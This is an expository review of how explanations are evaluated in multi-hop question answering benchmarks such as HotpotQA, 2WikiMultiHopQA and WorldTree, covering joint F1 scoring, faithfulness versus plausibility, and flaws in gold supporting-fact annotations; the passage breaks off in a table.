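# Evaluating Explanations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Benchmarks

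## What counts as an explanation in multi-hop question answering?

Question answering is a natural language processing task in which a computer system answers questions written in ordinary language, usually from texts that come with the question. In the simplest version, a single sentence holds the answer. A multi-hop question should be answerable only by combining two or more facts, often from different documents. For instance, to find out when the singer of Radiohead was born, a reader has to learn from one page that the singer is Thom Yorke and from another when Yorke was born. Researchers collect such questions and their correct answers into benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems.

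Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, note that a "hop" can be a step between documents or between sections of one long document, and they offer a definition that covers both. A system receives a question *q* and a set of contexts *C*. It should return an answer *a* if *C* contains a subset *P* of at least two contexts that together entail that *a* answers *q*, and otherwise report that *q* has no answer in *C*. The members of *P*, ordered so that each leads to the next and the last leads to *a*, form a reasoning chain. In explainable multi-hop question answering, the system must output this chain, or some representation of it, along with the answer.

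There is less agreement on what the chain should explain. In *A Survey on Explainability in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas (2020) found no consensus on the nature of explanation and chose to treat it as an account of how the model got from the problem to its conclusion. Most datasets, however, record a person's reasons why the answer is correct, and these can be quite different from the reasons a particular system produced that answer.

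### A question from HotpotQA

HotpotQA is one of the most widely used multi-hop benchmarks. When Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HOTPOTQA*, introduced it, they printed an example that asks for the former band of a certain member of the rock group Mother Love Bone, namely the one who died just before the album "Apple" came out. Two Wikipedia paragraphs go with the question. In paraphrase, and with the original sentence numbers, the paragraph on the album *Return to Olympus* runs:

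- [1] *Return to Olympus* is the only album by Malfunkshun, an alternative rock band.
- [2] By the time it appeared the band had split, and Andrew Wood, its lead singer and later a member of Mother Love Bone, was dead of a drug overdose (1990).
- [3] Stone Gossard of Pearl Jam put the songs together and issued the record on his own label.

The paragraph on Mother Love Bone runs:

- [4] Mother Love Bone was an American rock band, formed in Seattle in 1987.
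- [5] It was active until 1990.
- [6] The personality and songs of its frontman, Andrew Wood, helped the group to the top of the Seattle scene.
- [7] Wood died days before the planned release of the debut album, "Apple", and the group's hopes died with him.
- [8] The album came out some months later.

The answer is Malfunkshun. The dataset also lists sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 as the supporting facts, the sentences that provide evidence for the answer. Sentence 7 identifies Wood as the member, sentences 4 and 6 show that he was in Mother Love Bone, and sentences 1 and 2 identify his earlier band. The recorded answer and supporting facts are the gold annotations used to score a system's output.

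Yang and colleagues gathered 112,779 such examples from online crowd workers. Their pilot studies had shown that workers given an arbitrary set of paragraphs can rarely think of a sensible question that needs all of them, so the researchers chose the paragraphs in linked pairs. They took the first paragraph of every article in English Wikipedia and recorded which other articles it linked to. A link usually marks a real relation between two things, and the subject of the linked article can then serve as the bridge entity, as Thom Yorke does in the Radiohead question. Some pages, such as those on countries, are linked from many articles they have little in common with, so the researchers restricted the bridges to pages they had selected by hand.

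Three times out of four, the procedure drew a linked pair and a worker wrote a bridge question about it. Otherwise it drew two entities from one of 42 lists of similar things, and the worker wrote a comparison question, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. Some comparison questions have yes-or-no answers so that answering them requires both articles. The Iron Maiden article alone is enough to work out which of Iron Maiden and AC/DC comes from the UK, but not whether the two bands come from the same country. After writing the question, the same worker marked the supporting facts. The HotpotQA annotations therefore record what one person thought the answer rests on, when that person already had a route to the answer in mind.

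The researchers then sorted the questions by difficulty. They reserved for training 18,089 mostly single-hop questions and another 56,814 that their own model answered correctly with high confidence. The development set and the two test sets, of 7,405 questions each, come from the harder remainder. In a hand-checked sample of 100 development and test questions, 42 required the reader to identify a bridge entity first, 27 were comparisons, and 15 asked for the one entity that meets several conditions. Six needed only one of the two paragraphs.

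A system answers these questions in one of two settings. In the distractor setting, it receives ten shuffled paragraphs: the two gold paragraphs that the worker saw, and eight that a search program retrieved because their wording resembles the question. In the full-wiki setting, it has to find its evidence among the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them. A sentence missing from the system's supporting facts is therefore always a selection error in the distractor setting, but in the full-wiki setting the search may never have retrieved it.

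Two later benchmarks appear throughout the literature. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, which has 192,606 questions generated from templates using Wikipedia text and the structured database Wikidata. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of the same name, which joins existing single-hop questions into 24,814 questions of two to four hops, chosen so that each later step should need the answer to an earlier one. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, some of them marked as supporting. All three datasets are still in use, and *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) audited them as the standard benchmarks.

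### Sentences, triples and free text

In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets with explanations written or marked by people and sorted them into highlights, structured explanations and free text. HotpotQA's supporting facts are highlights, which are words, phrases or whole sentences from the input. A system that selects sentences can choose the wrong ones, but it cannot misstate its source. It also leaves the reader to work out how the sentences fit together. For example, the list "1, 2, 4, 6, 7" doesn't show that Andrew Wood is the link.

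Structured explanations make the links explicit. In *R4C*, Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019) had workers explain HotpotQA questions, including the Mother Love Bone question, in steps that are each a triple of entity, relation and entity. One step for that question is that Malfunkshun is a rock band, and another is that Andrew Wood is a member of Mother Love Bone. The steps need not use the passages' wording. Sentence 1 contains the first of these facts but also includes whose album *Return to Olympus* is, which the reasoning does not need. Inoue and colleagues regard triples as a finer test than sentences because sentences can contain such unneeded information.

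2WikiMultiHopQA provides both supporting sentences and evidence triples. One of its questions asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The supporting sentences name both parents of the 7th Earl and both parents of the 6th. The evidence triples contain only the two facts needed for the answer, that the 7th Earl's father was the 6th Earl and that the 6th Earl's father was the 5th.

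Free-text explanations have no such restrictions, and language models have made them the familiar kind. A model writes a reasoning trace, a series of intermediate steps, before or alongside its answer. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace from Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether *Please Give* or *Moonstruck* has the director who was born first. The model wrote that Norman Jewison, born in 1926, directed *Moonstruck* and that Nicole Holofcener, born in 1960, directed *Please Give*, with a numbered source for each of these four claims. It concluded that Jewison was born earlier, but then answered *Please Give*. Every step in the trace is correct, and together the steps show that the answer should be *Moonstruck*. A list of selected sentences would have made the error less obvious, because it would have contained no conclusion that contradicted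 the answer. Free text can also go wrong in more ways, since a trace may include claims that no source contains.

### Five properties of an explanation

People call an explanation good for several different reasons, whatever its form. The Mother Love Bone question is a small example that shows how an explanation can be good for one of these reasons but not another.

Agreement with gold annotations is the easiest to measure. It is the overlap between the facts a system selects and the facts the annotator marked, so measuring it only requires comparing two lists of sentence numbers. A system that returns sentences 1, 2 and 7 finds three of the five gold sentences and selects no others.

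Evidence is sufficient if it establishes the answer on its own. Sentences 1, 2 and 7 are arguably sufficient, because they say that Wood died just before "Apple" was due, that he belonged to Mother Love Bone, and that he had sung in Malfunkshun. So an explanation can be sufficient and still agree only in part with the annotation. Sufficiency can also be defined relative to a model. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for systems that extract evidence from text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) give the model only the selected evidence and measure how far its confidence in its original answer falls. If *m*(*x*) is the probability the model assigns to that answer on the full input *x*, and *r* is the explanation, the score is *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*), and a lower score means greater sufficiency. Evidence that would satisfy any careful reader may still fail this test if the model was relying on something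 else.

Conversely, evidence is necessary if the answer is no longer reached without it. Tao and colleagues distinguish two senses of necessity. Evidence is conceptually necessary when the text without it contains no sufficient path to the answer. It is behaviourally necessary for a given model when the model answers correctly with the full text and incorrectly once the evidence is removed. Without sentence 7 and anything else that dates Wood's death relative to the release of "Apple", the text no longer proves which member the question means. But sentence 2 still mentions a Mother Love Bone member who died and the band he was in earlier, and the text offers no other candidate. A model could easily guess Malfunkshun from this, or recall the answer from its training.

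DeYoung and colleagues propose a related measure, comprehensiveness, which is *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*), the fall in confidence when the whole explanation is removed at once. A larger fall is better. Comprehensiveness does not test whether each sentence in the explanation is necessary. If two sentences both say that Wood was in Mother Love Bone, deleting either one may change nothing, while deleting both changes the answer.

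*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) gives a more concrete version, in which a good explanation contains all the information the model used to predict its answer and no other information. The paper applies this to wrong answers too. If a system answered "Pearl Jam" because it relied on sentence 3, then sentence 3 would be the right explanation, even though it matches none of the gold facts, and showing it would let the user see the mistake.

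Researchers cannot directly observe a neural network's reasoning process, so they usually test whether an explanation is faithful by deleting parts of the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that a highlight is commonly considered faithful when it is both sufficient and comprehensive for the model. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests assume the parts of an input contribute to the decision independently of one another, an assumption they do not endorse. It fits multi-hop questions poorly because they are designed so that one sentence makes another useful. Deletion results are still evidence about faithfulness, but they do not define it. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes and will always have some counterexample.

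Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, so it depends on who they are. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, give the example of a perfect explanation in Spanish, which is useless to someone who reads only English. DeYoung and colleagues treat agreement with human annotations as a sign of plausibility. This is convenient because no one has to be asked to judge the explanation, but it also causes confusion because the two can differ. A reader might well find sentences 1, 2 and 7 more convincing than the full gold set, which is longer and partly redundant.

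Plausibility and faithfulness are the two properties people most often confuse, and Schuff and colleagues use a thought experiment to separate them. Suppose system A gives an explanation that reflects how it reached its answer and also convinces the user that the answer is correct. If system B replaces A and shows the same explanation, the explanation is just as plausible, but it is no longer faithful if B reaches the answer in a different way. In the running example, A might find Wood through sentence 7 and then look up his earlier band, while B might have memorized the answer in training and show the user the same five sentences.

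This hardly matters for some purposes. A user can check that Malfunkshun is the right answer from the five sentences, regardless of how B reached it. But it matters a great deal when the user draws conclusions about the system. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind in this situation.

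They also reject the obvious remedy of asking people to judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Gold annotations cannot establish faithfulness either, because they record what a person thinks the model should have relied on.

Replacing A with B does not change agreement with the gold annotations, or sufficiency in the sense of what the sentences establish for a reader. It can change behavioural necessity, because testing that means running the system again on altered text. HotpotQA ranks systems by a joint score that combines the accuracy of the answer with the accuracy of the supporting facts. A and B would receive the same joint score, because it uses only the system's output and the gold annotations.

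## How is the joint score computed, and what does it hide?

To compute the joint score, HotpotQA first counts the words that the system's answer shares with the gold answer, and the sentences that its explanation shares with the gold supporting facts.

### From words and sentences to one number

The benchmark's evaluation script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, first puts both answers into lower case and removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is 1 if the two answers are then identical and 0 otherwise. Three further measures give partial credit for shared words:

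- Answer precision: P_ans = shared words ÷ words in the system's answer
- Answer recall: R_ans = shared words ÷ words in the gold answer
- Answer F1 = 2 × P_ans × R_ans ÷ (P_ans + R_ans)

Extra words lower precision, and missing words lower recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are high. For instance, Schuff and colleagues mention a system that answered "Firth of Clyde, Scotland" when the gold answer was "Firth of Clyde". The precision is 3/4, the recall is 1 and the F1 is 0.86. The exact match score is 0, although the researchers accepted the answer when they checked it by hand. Yes-or-no answers get no partial credit.

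The measures for supporting facts work the same way but count sentences:

- Support precision: P_sup = gold sentences selected ÷ all sentences selected
- Support recall: R_sup = gold sentences selected ÷ all gold sentences
- Support F1 = 2 × P_sup × R_sup ÷ (P_sup + R_sup)

Exact match is 1 only if the selected set is identical to the gold set. In the Mother Love Bone question, a system that selects sentences 1, 2 and 7 has a precision of 1, a recall of 3/5 and an F1 of 0.75. The system can list the sentences in any order, so the score does not measure whether it can identify which reasoning step comes first.

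Yang and colleagues then combine the two comparisons for each question:

- Joint precision: P_joint = P_ans × P_sup
- Joint recall: R_joint = R_ans × R_sup
- Joint F1 = 2 × P_joint × R_joint ÷ (P_joint + R_joint)

Joint exact match is 1 only if the answer and the supporting facts both match exactly. The script averages each measure over all questions, and the leaderboard ranks systems by average joint F1.

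If the answer is exactly right, P_ans and R_ans are both 1, so joint F1 equals support F1. The system that answers "Malfunkshun" and selects sentences 1, 2 and 7 therefore gets 0.75. If the supporting facts are exactly right, joint F1 equals answer F1. If the answer shares no words with the gold answer, joint F1 is 0 whatever the system selects. The script never compares the system's answer with the system's own supporting facts.

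### Multiplying F1 scores instead

*ExpMRC* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a reading comprehension benchmark in English and Chinese that also requires evidence, combines the two comparisons differently. It multiplies answer F1 by evidence F1 for each question, then averages the products over all questions.

The two methods can give different scores for the same output. Suppose an answer contains half the gold words and no others, so P_ans = 1 and R_ans = 0.5. The system also selects every gold sentence and an equal number of unneeded ones, so P_sup = 0.5 and R_sup = 1. Both F1 scores are 0.67, and their product is 0.44. HotpotQA's method gives a joint precision and joint recall of 0.5 each, so joint F1 is 0.50.

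If the system instead selects too few sentences, with P_sup = 1 and R_sup = 0.5, the product of the F1 scores is still 0.44. But joint precision is now 1 and joint recall is 0.25, so joint F1 is only 0.40. In general, HotpotQA's method gives a higher score than the product when the answer and the support err in opposite directions, one too long and the other too short, and a lower score when they err in the same direction. The methods agree whenever precision equals recall for either the answer or the support. There seems to be little reason to score a short answer higher when it comes with too many sentences, since the missing words have nothing to do with the surplus sentences. Still, the difference is usually modest, and the two methods share their more serious limitations.

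Each combines a question's answer and evidence scores before averaging across questions. The average therefore depends on whether good answers and good evidence occur on the same questions. Cui and colleagues found an example of this effect in C3, a set of Chinese multiple-choice exam questions. One of their systems used the sentence most similar to the question and predicted answer as evidence. Another learned from automatically generated labels which evidence to select. On the development set, the second system scored higher on both answers (76.4 against 73.1, out of 100) and evidence (64.3 against 63.2), but its combined score was slightly lower (50.7 against 50.9).

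Cui and colleagues checked the outputs and found that the second system more often had better evidence for wrong answers or worse evidence for right ones. Because a multiple-choice answer scores either 0 or 1, the size of this shift can be calculated from the averages. On the questions each system got right, average evidence F1 was about 70 for the first system and 66 for the second. On the questions each got wrong, it was about 46 and 58. The overall score counts evidence only when the answer is right, so it reflects the second system's lower F1 on those questions but not its higher F1 on the questions it got wrong.

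### Scores for systems and people

The baseline system that Yang and colleagues built for HotpotQA had an answer F1 of 58.99, a support F1 of 66.62 and a joint F1 of 41.37 on the distractor test set. In the full-wiki setting, where it also had to find the paragraphs, its joint F1 was 17.85. The best distractor entry on the HotpotQA leaderboard, Beam Retrieval from August 2023, has a joint F1 of 77.54.

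To estimate human performance, Yang and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions and had at least three more crowd workers answer each one. They then scored the original worker's response against the new response that matched it best. The original workers had an answer F1 of 91.40 and a joint F1 of 82.55, but a joint exact match score of only 52.30. Two people who both understand a question will often differ in the wording of the answer or in the exact sentences they mark, which is a good reason to give partial credit, as joint F1 does. But some explanations earn partial credit without containing what a reader needs.

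### A right answer with the wrong evidence

Schuff and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a real output from a HotpotQA system. The question asks for the area of the desert that Ghanzi is in the middle of. The answer is 900,000 km². The two gold supporting facts are that Ghanzi is a town in the middle of the Kalahari Desert and that the Kalahari extends for 900,000 km².

The system gave the right answer. As its explanation, it selected the gold sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari, along with an irrelevant sentence about the size of Ghanzi. It left out the sentence that contains the answer. The scores are:

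- P_ans = 1 and R_ans = 1, so answer F1 = 1
- P_sup = 1/2 and R_sup = 1/2, so support F1 = 0.5
- P_joint = 1/2 and R_joint = 1/2, so joint F1 = 0.5

Schuff and colleagues argue that this explanation has no value to the user, who cannot tell from it whether the answer is correct. This is slightly overstated, because the user can at least learn from the first sentence which desert to look up. But nothing in the explanation supports the figure of 900,000 km², and the only sentence about size is about the wrong place.

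The score would be the same if the system had selected the sentence about the Kalahari's area and left out the one about Ghanzi's location, because joint F1 counts every gold sentence equally, whether or not it contains the answer. But a user could then see where the figure came from and would only have to check that Ghanzi is in the Kalahari.

It also cannot show how the system found the right figure. The output and the score would be the same whether the system read the sentence about the Kalahari but left it out of the explanation, which Schuff and colleagues call using a silent fact, or found the figure some other way.

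### A wrong answer with a useful explanation

The opposite problem arises when the answer is wrong but the explanation shows why. For example, a system might answer the Mother Love Bone question with "Pearl Jam" and select only sentence 3. Answer F1 is 0 because "Pearl Jam" shares no words with "Malfunkshun", and support F1 is 0 because sentence 3 is not a gold supporting fact, so joint F1 is also 0.

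Schuff and colleagues argue that an explanation like this should score above 0. When the answer scores 0, joint F1 is also 0, whether the system selected the sentence that misled it, all five gold sentences, or five sentences at random. This makes joint F1 a poor measure of explanations, particularly since users most need a good explanation when the answer is wrong. It is still reasonable as a score for overall task success, since one could argue that a benchmark should reward correct answers and that a system should not rise in the rankings by explaining its mistakes well.

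However, a wrong answer can still earn partial credit. Suppose a system answered the Ghanzi question with "500 km²" and selected exactly the two gold sentences. After normalization, the gold answer is two words, "900000" and "km²", and the system's answer contains one of them. Its answer F1 is 0.5 and its support F1 is 1, so its joint F1 is 0.5, the same as the real system received for the right answer with half the evidence. In the invented case, though, the user can see that the answer is wrong by comparing it with the second gold sentence.

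### Different systems with the same average

Averaging over many questions hides more differences. Imagine three systems:

- System X always gives the right answer, but only half of the sentences it selects are gold, and it finds only half of the gold sentences.
- System Y always selects exactly the gold sentences, but its answer is right only half the time and otherwise shares no words with the gold answer.
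- System Z gets both the answer and the supporting facts exactly right on half the questions, and gets both completely wrong on the rest.

| System | Answer F1 | Support F1 | Joint F1 | Joint exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Y | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three have the same joint F1 but suit different users. X suits someone who only needs answers. Someone who intends to read the evidence before acting might prefer Y, because it always selects the right sentences, and the user can often spot a wrong answer by reading them. Z is excellent on half the questions, but on the other half it provides no correct evidence for checking the answer. Joint exact match distinguishes X from the other two but not Y from Z.

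Real systems can differ in much the same way. Two neighbouring entries in the distractor table of the HotpotQA leaderboard have almost the same joint F1:

| Entry | Answer F1 | Support F1 | Support exact match | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGNN (2019) | 65.75 | 76.79 | 38.74 | 52.82 |
| RoBERTa-L Two-step Model (2021) | 80.36 | 64.01 | 1.10 | 52.50 |

The RoBERTa system scores almost 15 points higher on answers, but it selects exactly the gold sentences on only about one question in a hundred, compared with more than a third for KGNN. KGNN ranks one place higher on the leaderboard because its joint F1 is 0.32 higher. That difference is weak evidence of which system is more useful, or even of which gives better explanations for its correct answers.

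In their 2022 paper, Schuff and colleagues call the general problem conflation. If one score depends on several qualities, a higher score does not show which of them improved, and some may have got worse. They also constructed artificial systems for extreme cases. One pairs every gold answer with random sentences from the wrong articles, and another pairs random answers with the gold sentences. The first must have a joint F1 of 0 because it never selects a gold sentence. The second will be close to 0 because a random answer will rarely share words with the gold one. Joint F1 therefore puts both systems at the bottom of the scale, even though the first answers every question correctly and the second always shows the right evidence.

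### What the joint score adds

Joint F1 still contains information that the separate averages lack. Suppose a fourth system, W, gives the right answer on half the questions and selects the right sentences only on the other half. Its average answer F1 and support F1 are both 0.5, the same as Z's, so these averages don't distinguish the two systems. But W never gives a right answer with the right evidence, so its joint F1 is 0.

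Yang and colleagues designed the joint measures to penalize systems that do poorly at either task. In an extreme case, one entry in the full-wiki table of the HotpotQA leaderboard has an answer F1 of 70.96 but a support F1 of 0. Its joint F1 is therefore 0, and it ranks below the original baseline, whose answer F1 is only 32.89. This penalty is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to find systems whose answers users can check. It also removes the incentive to maximize answer accuracy and ignore the supporting facts.

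A more recent example is *XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026), a benchmark of HotpotQA questions and their paragraphs translated into a mixture of 24 languages. The question and answer share a language, but each paragraph's language is chosen at random. A system might have to answer a Portuguese question using one Swedish paragraph and one Dutch one. The best system in the paper combines a selector, which chooses sentences from the supplied paragraphs, with a reader, which writes an answer from those sentences. Both are versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model.

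This system has an answer F1 of 51.62, a support F1 of 84.23 and a joint F1 of 40.49. Its selector finds exactly the gold set of sentences on only 57.42% of the questions. These errors seem to have little effect on answer F1, which rises only to 55.62 when the reader receives the gold sentences instead of the selector's choices, but they show up in the 11.13-point gap between answer F1 and joint F1. Barati and colleagues argue that evaluating answers alone would miss this problem, and that evidence scores discourage researchers from counting unsupported answers as complete successes.

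The gap between answer F1 and joint F1 does not measure the proportion of answers that lack support, because joint F1 is lower whenever the selector makes mistakes on questions that the reader answers at least partly correctly. If the selector's mistakes were spread evenly over good and bad answers, a support F1 of 84.23 would reduce an answer F1 of 51.62 to roughly 43.5, which accounts for about eight of the eleven points in the gap.

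The size of the gap between answer F1 and joint F1 also doesn't reliably show which system has better support. A weaker system in the same study, made of a selector and a reader trained on English HotpotQA, has an answer F1 of 18.48 and a joint F1 of 12.91. Its gap of 5.57 points is about half as large, even though its support F1 is only 43.69. The gap is small mainly because the system's answer F1 is so low. Its joint F1 is 70% of its answer F1, compared with 78% for the better system.

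Barati and colleagues are also cautious about what the gap means. They note that measuring how often the system gets answer credit without exact support would require its answer and selected sentences for each question, and their archive lacks a complete set of these outputs for the full system. The reader receives only the selected sentences, so it cannot have taken an answer from an unselected sentence in the supplied paragraphs, as the system in the Ghanzi example may have done. It could still have guessed or relied on parametric knowledge, meaning information learned in training. The selected sentences might also be good evidence that the original annotator did not mark, in which case joint F1 penalizes the system for disagreeing with the annotation even though its answer is well supported.

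## Are the annotated supporting facts a sound standard?

A support score is only as good as the annotations behind it. HotpotQA's annotations mark whole sentences, which are a coarse unit for describing an inference, and one worker's list of supporting facts can leave out other evidence that is just as good. Some annotations in HotpotQA and its successors are also wrong.

### Facts smaller than a sentence

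A system gets full credit for selecting a gold sentence even if only one of the facts in it matters. Inoue and colleagues therefore had workers write R4C's explanations as triples. R4C requires a system to give both an answer and a derivation, which is a set of such triples in which each triple is a step.

Two people rarely write a step in the same words, so the scoring has to allow for near matches. It pairs the steps of the system's derivation, D, with the steps of a gold derivation, G, using each step at most once. Every pair has a similarity between 0 and 1, and the alignment score *c* is the highest total that any such pairing can reach. Precision and recall follow from *c*, and F1 combines them as before:

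- Precision = *c* ÷ number of steps in D
- Recall = *c* ÷ number of steps in G

In one of the paper's examples, D has three steps and G has five. The best pairing has similarities of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8, so *c* is 1.9, precision is 0.63, recall is 0.38 and F1 is 0.48. If a question has several gold derivations, the scoring uses the one with the highest *c*.

The similarity of two phrases depends on how many single-character edits it takes to turn one into the other, relative to their length. The full score averages this over both entities and the relation. The method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it compares spelling, not meaning. If one divides the edits by the length of the longer phrase, "is in" and "is located in" have a similarity of only 0.38, while "is a member of" and "is not a member of" have a similarity of 0.78.

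Inoue and colleagues reduced the problem of wording by collecting three gold derivations for each of 4,588 HotpotQA questions, 13,764 in all. They tested 256 crowd workers and kept the 45 who did the task well. About two-thirds of the derivations have only two steps. Other workers judged 95% of the derivations for development questions sufficient to answer the question without the articles, and the final development set contains only questions that passed this check.

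They then had qualified workers write derivations for 100 development questions and scored these as if a system had produced them. F1 was 69.0 with one gold derivation, 73.2 with two and 75.6 with three. Most of the improvement came from relations, where F1 rose from 55.5 to 70.0. With a single reference, a competent person therefore falls 31 points short of a perfect score, and much of that gap comes from phrasing. Even with three references, a system that scores 75 may explain its answers as well as a person would.

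Inoue and colleagues also tried two simple programs that start from the gold supporting sentences, so both would have a support F1 of 100. One extracts every relation it can find in those sentences and has a derivation F1 of only 16.5, because most of those relations are irrelevant to the question. The other keeps only each sentence's main verb and a phrase attached to it, and has a derivation F1 of 55.4. A system can therefore select the right sentences and still fail to identify the relevant information in them. These results don't show how often a modern language model would fail in this way, since neither program is designed to interpret the question.

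2WikiMultiHopQA has triples too, but its makers took them from Wikidata instead of asking people to write them. Ho and colleagues score a system's triples by precision and recall, as they do its supporting sentences, and extend HotpotQA's joint score to three parts:

- P_joint = P_ans × P_sup × P_evi
- R_joint = R_ans × R_sup × R_evi

Here "evi" stands for the evidence triples. Joint F1 is again the harmonic mean of the two products. Ho and colleagues compared a baseline system, adapted from HotpotQA's, with graduate students on 100 test questions:

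| | Answer F1 | Support F1 | Triple F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.48 | 69.90 | 16.74 | 9.79 |
| Students (average) | 82.34 | 92.63 | 75.63 | 66.69 |

The baseline finds most of the right sentences but very few of the right triples, which supports the complaint that sentence selection is too easy a test. The students also do much worse on triples than on sentences. Ho and colleagues suspect the main reason is that Wikidata may list several names for a person, while the gold triple contains only one. The three-part joint score makes these results harder to interpret. A system that scored 0.9 for both precision and recall on every part would have a joint F1 of 0.81 under HotpotQA's two-part rule but 0.73 under this one.

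### Valid evidence that nobody marked

Finer units do not help if the system has used different evidence to reach the answer. *Distantly-Supervised Evidence Retrieval Enables Question Answering without Evidence Annotation* (2021) describes DistDR, a system that learns to find evidence without seeing the gold supporting facts. On HotpotQA, only 65% of the evidence it extracted matched the gold. In 28% of the mismatches, it had found valid alternative evidence, and in another 38% a single piece of evidence was enough to answer the question. One question mentions two films, *The Mist* and *The Green Mile*. Either film is enough to identify their director, Frank Darabont, but the annotation includes only one.

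By these figures, valid alternatives make up roughly a tenth of what DistDR extracted. They were also useful, since training the system only on evidence that matched the gold made its answers worse.

*Mitigating False-Negative Contexts in Multi-document Question Answering with Retrieval Marginalization* (2021) reports a model that answered more accurately than competing models but matched the annotated evidence less well. In a HotpotQA example, the gold evidence comes from the page on the E Street Band, but the page on David Sancious also contains the information needed to answer the question. This was in the full-wiki setting. The ten paragraphs of the distractor setting should contain fewer unannotated alternatives, although the distractors resemble the question.

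### Expert judgement against the gold explanation

These studies show that alternatives exist, but they do not measure how much the scores would change if experts judged every explanation on its merits. In *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to measure this with school science questions. They used WorldTree V2, a collection of about 4,400 exam questions, each with one gold explanation that combines an average of six short facts from a stock of about 9,000.

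In one question about what will most likely happen when people clear trees from land, the answer is soil erosion. The gold explanation is that plant roots inhibit erosion and that removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. A model combined the facts that tree roots decrease erosion, that clearing a forest means cutting down trees, and that more deforestation means more erosion. This is a good explanation, but it shares no facts with the gold one, so it fails the automatic evaluation completely.

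Jansen and colleagues distinguish relevance from completeness, which a comparison with gold facts tends to conflate. Relevance is the share of an explanation's facts that bear on the question and answer. An explanation is complete if its facts together lead from the question to the answer without a significant gap. Five true facts about soil could all be relevant to the erosion question and still not explain why clearing trees matters.

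To measure relevance better, two language models were used to shortlist about 29 facts per question. Two science teachers per question then rated each fact from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (core). The teachers judged 98.5% of the gold facts relevant, but they also found 80,600 relevant facts missing from the gold explanations, about 18 per question, and rated more than half of these important or core. The gold explanations were therefore mostly right but far from exhaustive. The two teachers gave a fact the same rating only 61% of the time, largely because some teachers wanted more detail than others.

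The researchers then compared three models on 50 development questions. T5-UnifiedQA writes out an explanation. TFR-BERT ranks the stored facts and returns the top eight. The third model fills in schemas, prepared patterns for common kinds of scientific explanation. All three produced explanations of about eight facts. The automatic relevance score used the teachers' ratings, and an explanation counted as complete only if it contained every gold fact that the teachers rated important or core. For the manual scores, one of the researchers judged whether each explanation was complete, and a teacher who checked the judgements agreed with 89% of them.

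| Model | Relevance, automatic | Relevance, manual | Complete, automatic | Complete, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-UnifiedQA | 53% | 82% | 10% | 44% |
| TFR-BERT | 72% | 93% | 36% | 72% |
| Schemas | 74% | 79% | 21% | 44% |

The largest gap between automatic and manual scores is 36 percentage points, for TFR-BERT's completeness. The relative gap is larger for T5-UnifiedQA, whose manual completeness score is over four times its automatic one. For a benchmark, the unevenness of these gaps is a more serious problem than their size. If every model lost 30 points, the ranking would not change, but the automatic scores make the schema model look twice as good as T5-UnifiedQA on completeness, while the manual scores put them level. The schema model also has the highest automatic relevance and the lowest manual relevance.

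With 50 questions, 44% is only 22 explanations, so the tie is approximate. A separate test on ranking facts needs more caution. When Jansen and colleagues scored three models against the facts teachers had rated important or core, instead of the gold labels, TFR-BERT rose from last to first. But they had trained TFR-BERT on the teachers' ratings and the other two models on the gold explanations, so part of its rise may reflect training on the new standard.

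Subtracting 36 points from a system's support F1 would also be a mistake. WorldTree explanations are long, and many of the facts in its collection say nearly the same thing. In HotpotQA's distractor setting, an explanation is a few sentences from ten paragraphs, which leaves less room for alternative explanations.

### Errors in the gold annotations

Some annotations are correct but incomplete, and others contain mistakes. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave 250 HotpotQA questions to several language models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 66 questions as badly written and corrected the answers to six more. They attributed 91% of the models' errors on the original questions to flaws in the benchmark.

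In the reading comprehension datasets that Vendrow and colleagues checked, most of the problems came from questions so open-ended that no one could list every acceptable answer, so their finding doesn't mean that more than a quarter of HotpotQA's answers are wrong. They did not examine the supporting facts, but ambiguous questions affect those too. A system that reaches another defensible answer will probably cite different sentences for it and lose credit for both the answer and the supporting facts.

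Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, examined the evidence directly. They had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, turn each question's gold passages into triples and look for an unbroken path through them to the gold answer. It failed to find one for a small share of HotpotQA's validation questions and a much larger share of MuSiQue's:

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Flagged as unverifiable |
|---|---|---|
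| HotpotQA | 7,345 | 227 (3.1%) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 12,576 | 901 (7.2%) |
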